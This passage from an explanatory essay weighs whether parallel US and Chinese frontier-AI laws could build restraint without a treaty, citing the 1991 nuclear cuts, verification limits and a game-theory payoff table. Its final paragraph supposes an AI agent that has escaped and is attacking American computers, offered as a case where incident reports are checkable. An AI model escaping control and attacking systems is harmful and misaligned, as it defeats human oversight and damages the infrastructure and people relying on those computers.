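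Each country could then respond to the other's laws without negotiating a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear weapons. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. An AI version might begin with a Chinese standard that required tests of frontier models. That would make it harder for American politicians to argue that they can't regulate because China won't.

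### The case against

The 1991 example also shows the weakness of this approach. Neither side had a right to inspect the other's cuts, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed all of them. Outsiders can learn from a law what a company is supposed to do. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), they would also need a way to confirm facts such as how the company trained a model, which safety tests it ran and how much computing power it used, without exposing its secrets. Some frontier AI laws give a domestic regulator part of this ability, but none gives it to a foreign government.

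Outsiders can see much more of how American laws work in practice than of how Chinese officials apply a standard. Parallel laws would therefore reassure Beijing more than Washington, even if both countries enforced them equally well. American officials might see this as a reason to reveal less.

The more basic objection is that confidence in the other side may not be enough to produce restraint. Suppose a government values the possible outcomes like this:

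| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 8 | 4 |

If *q* is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Holding back is better only if *q* is above two thirds. A law that raised this government's estimate of *q* from 50% to 60% wouldn't change its policy. A few percentage points might change the policy of a government close to the threshold, but most governments won't be that close.

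The government might instead think that racing alone would win it a lasting advantage, worth 12 rather than 8. Racing is then better whatever the other country does, so the government would race even if the law abroad were perfectly reliable. Game theorists call the earlier case an assurance game and this one a prisoner's dilemma. Codification can help in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma a government also needs a reward for restraint or a penalty for racing, which one country's law on its own companies doesn't provide.

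It is unclear which situation the United States and China are in, and people within each government probably disagree. Trump dismisses extinction fears and talks about winning the AI race. Xi warns about loss of control while his government promotes AI throughout the economy. If leaders in both countries came to believe that an uncontrolled AI would also hurt the winner of the race, they would see less value in racing alone, and foreign safety laws would matter more to them.

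Institutions are another obstacle. Asia Society argues that in both countries the people who know how to test frontier models are not the same people as those with the authority to act. The previous AI dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024, did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. A state law could remain in force through such a change, but California's attorney general does not take part in the talks, and federal negotiators can't promise that the state will enforce its law.

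These objections are very strong against a promise to hold back a powerful model, because a government that wrongly trusted the promise might fall permanently behind. They are weaker against incident reporting, because if China warned the United States that an agent had escaped and was attacking American computers, American engineers could check the warning against their own systems within hours, whether or not they trusted the law that led to it.
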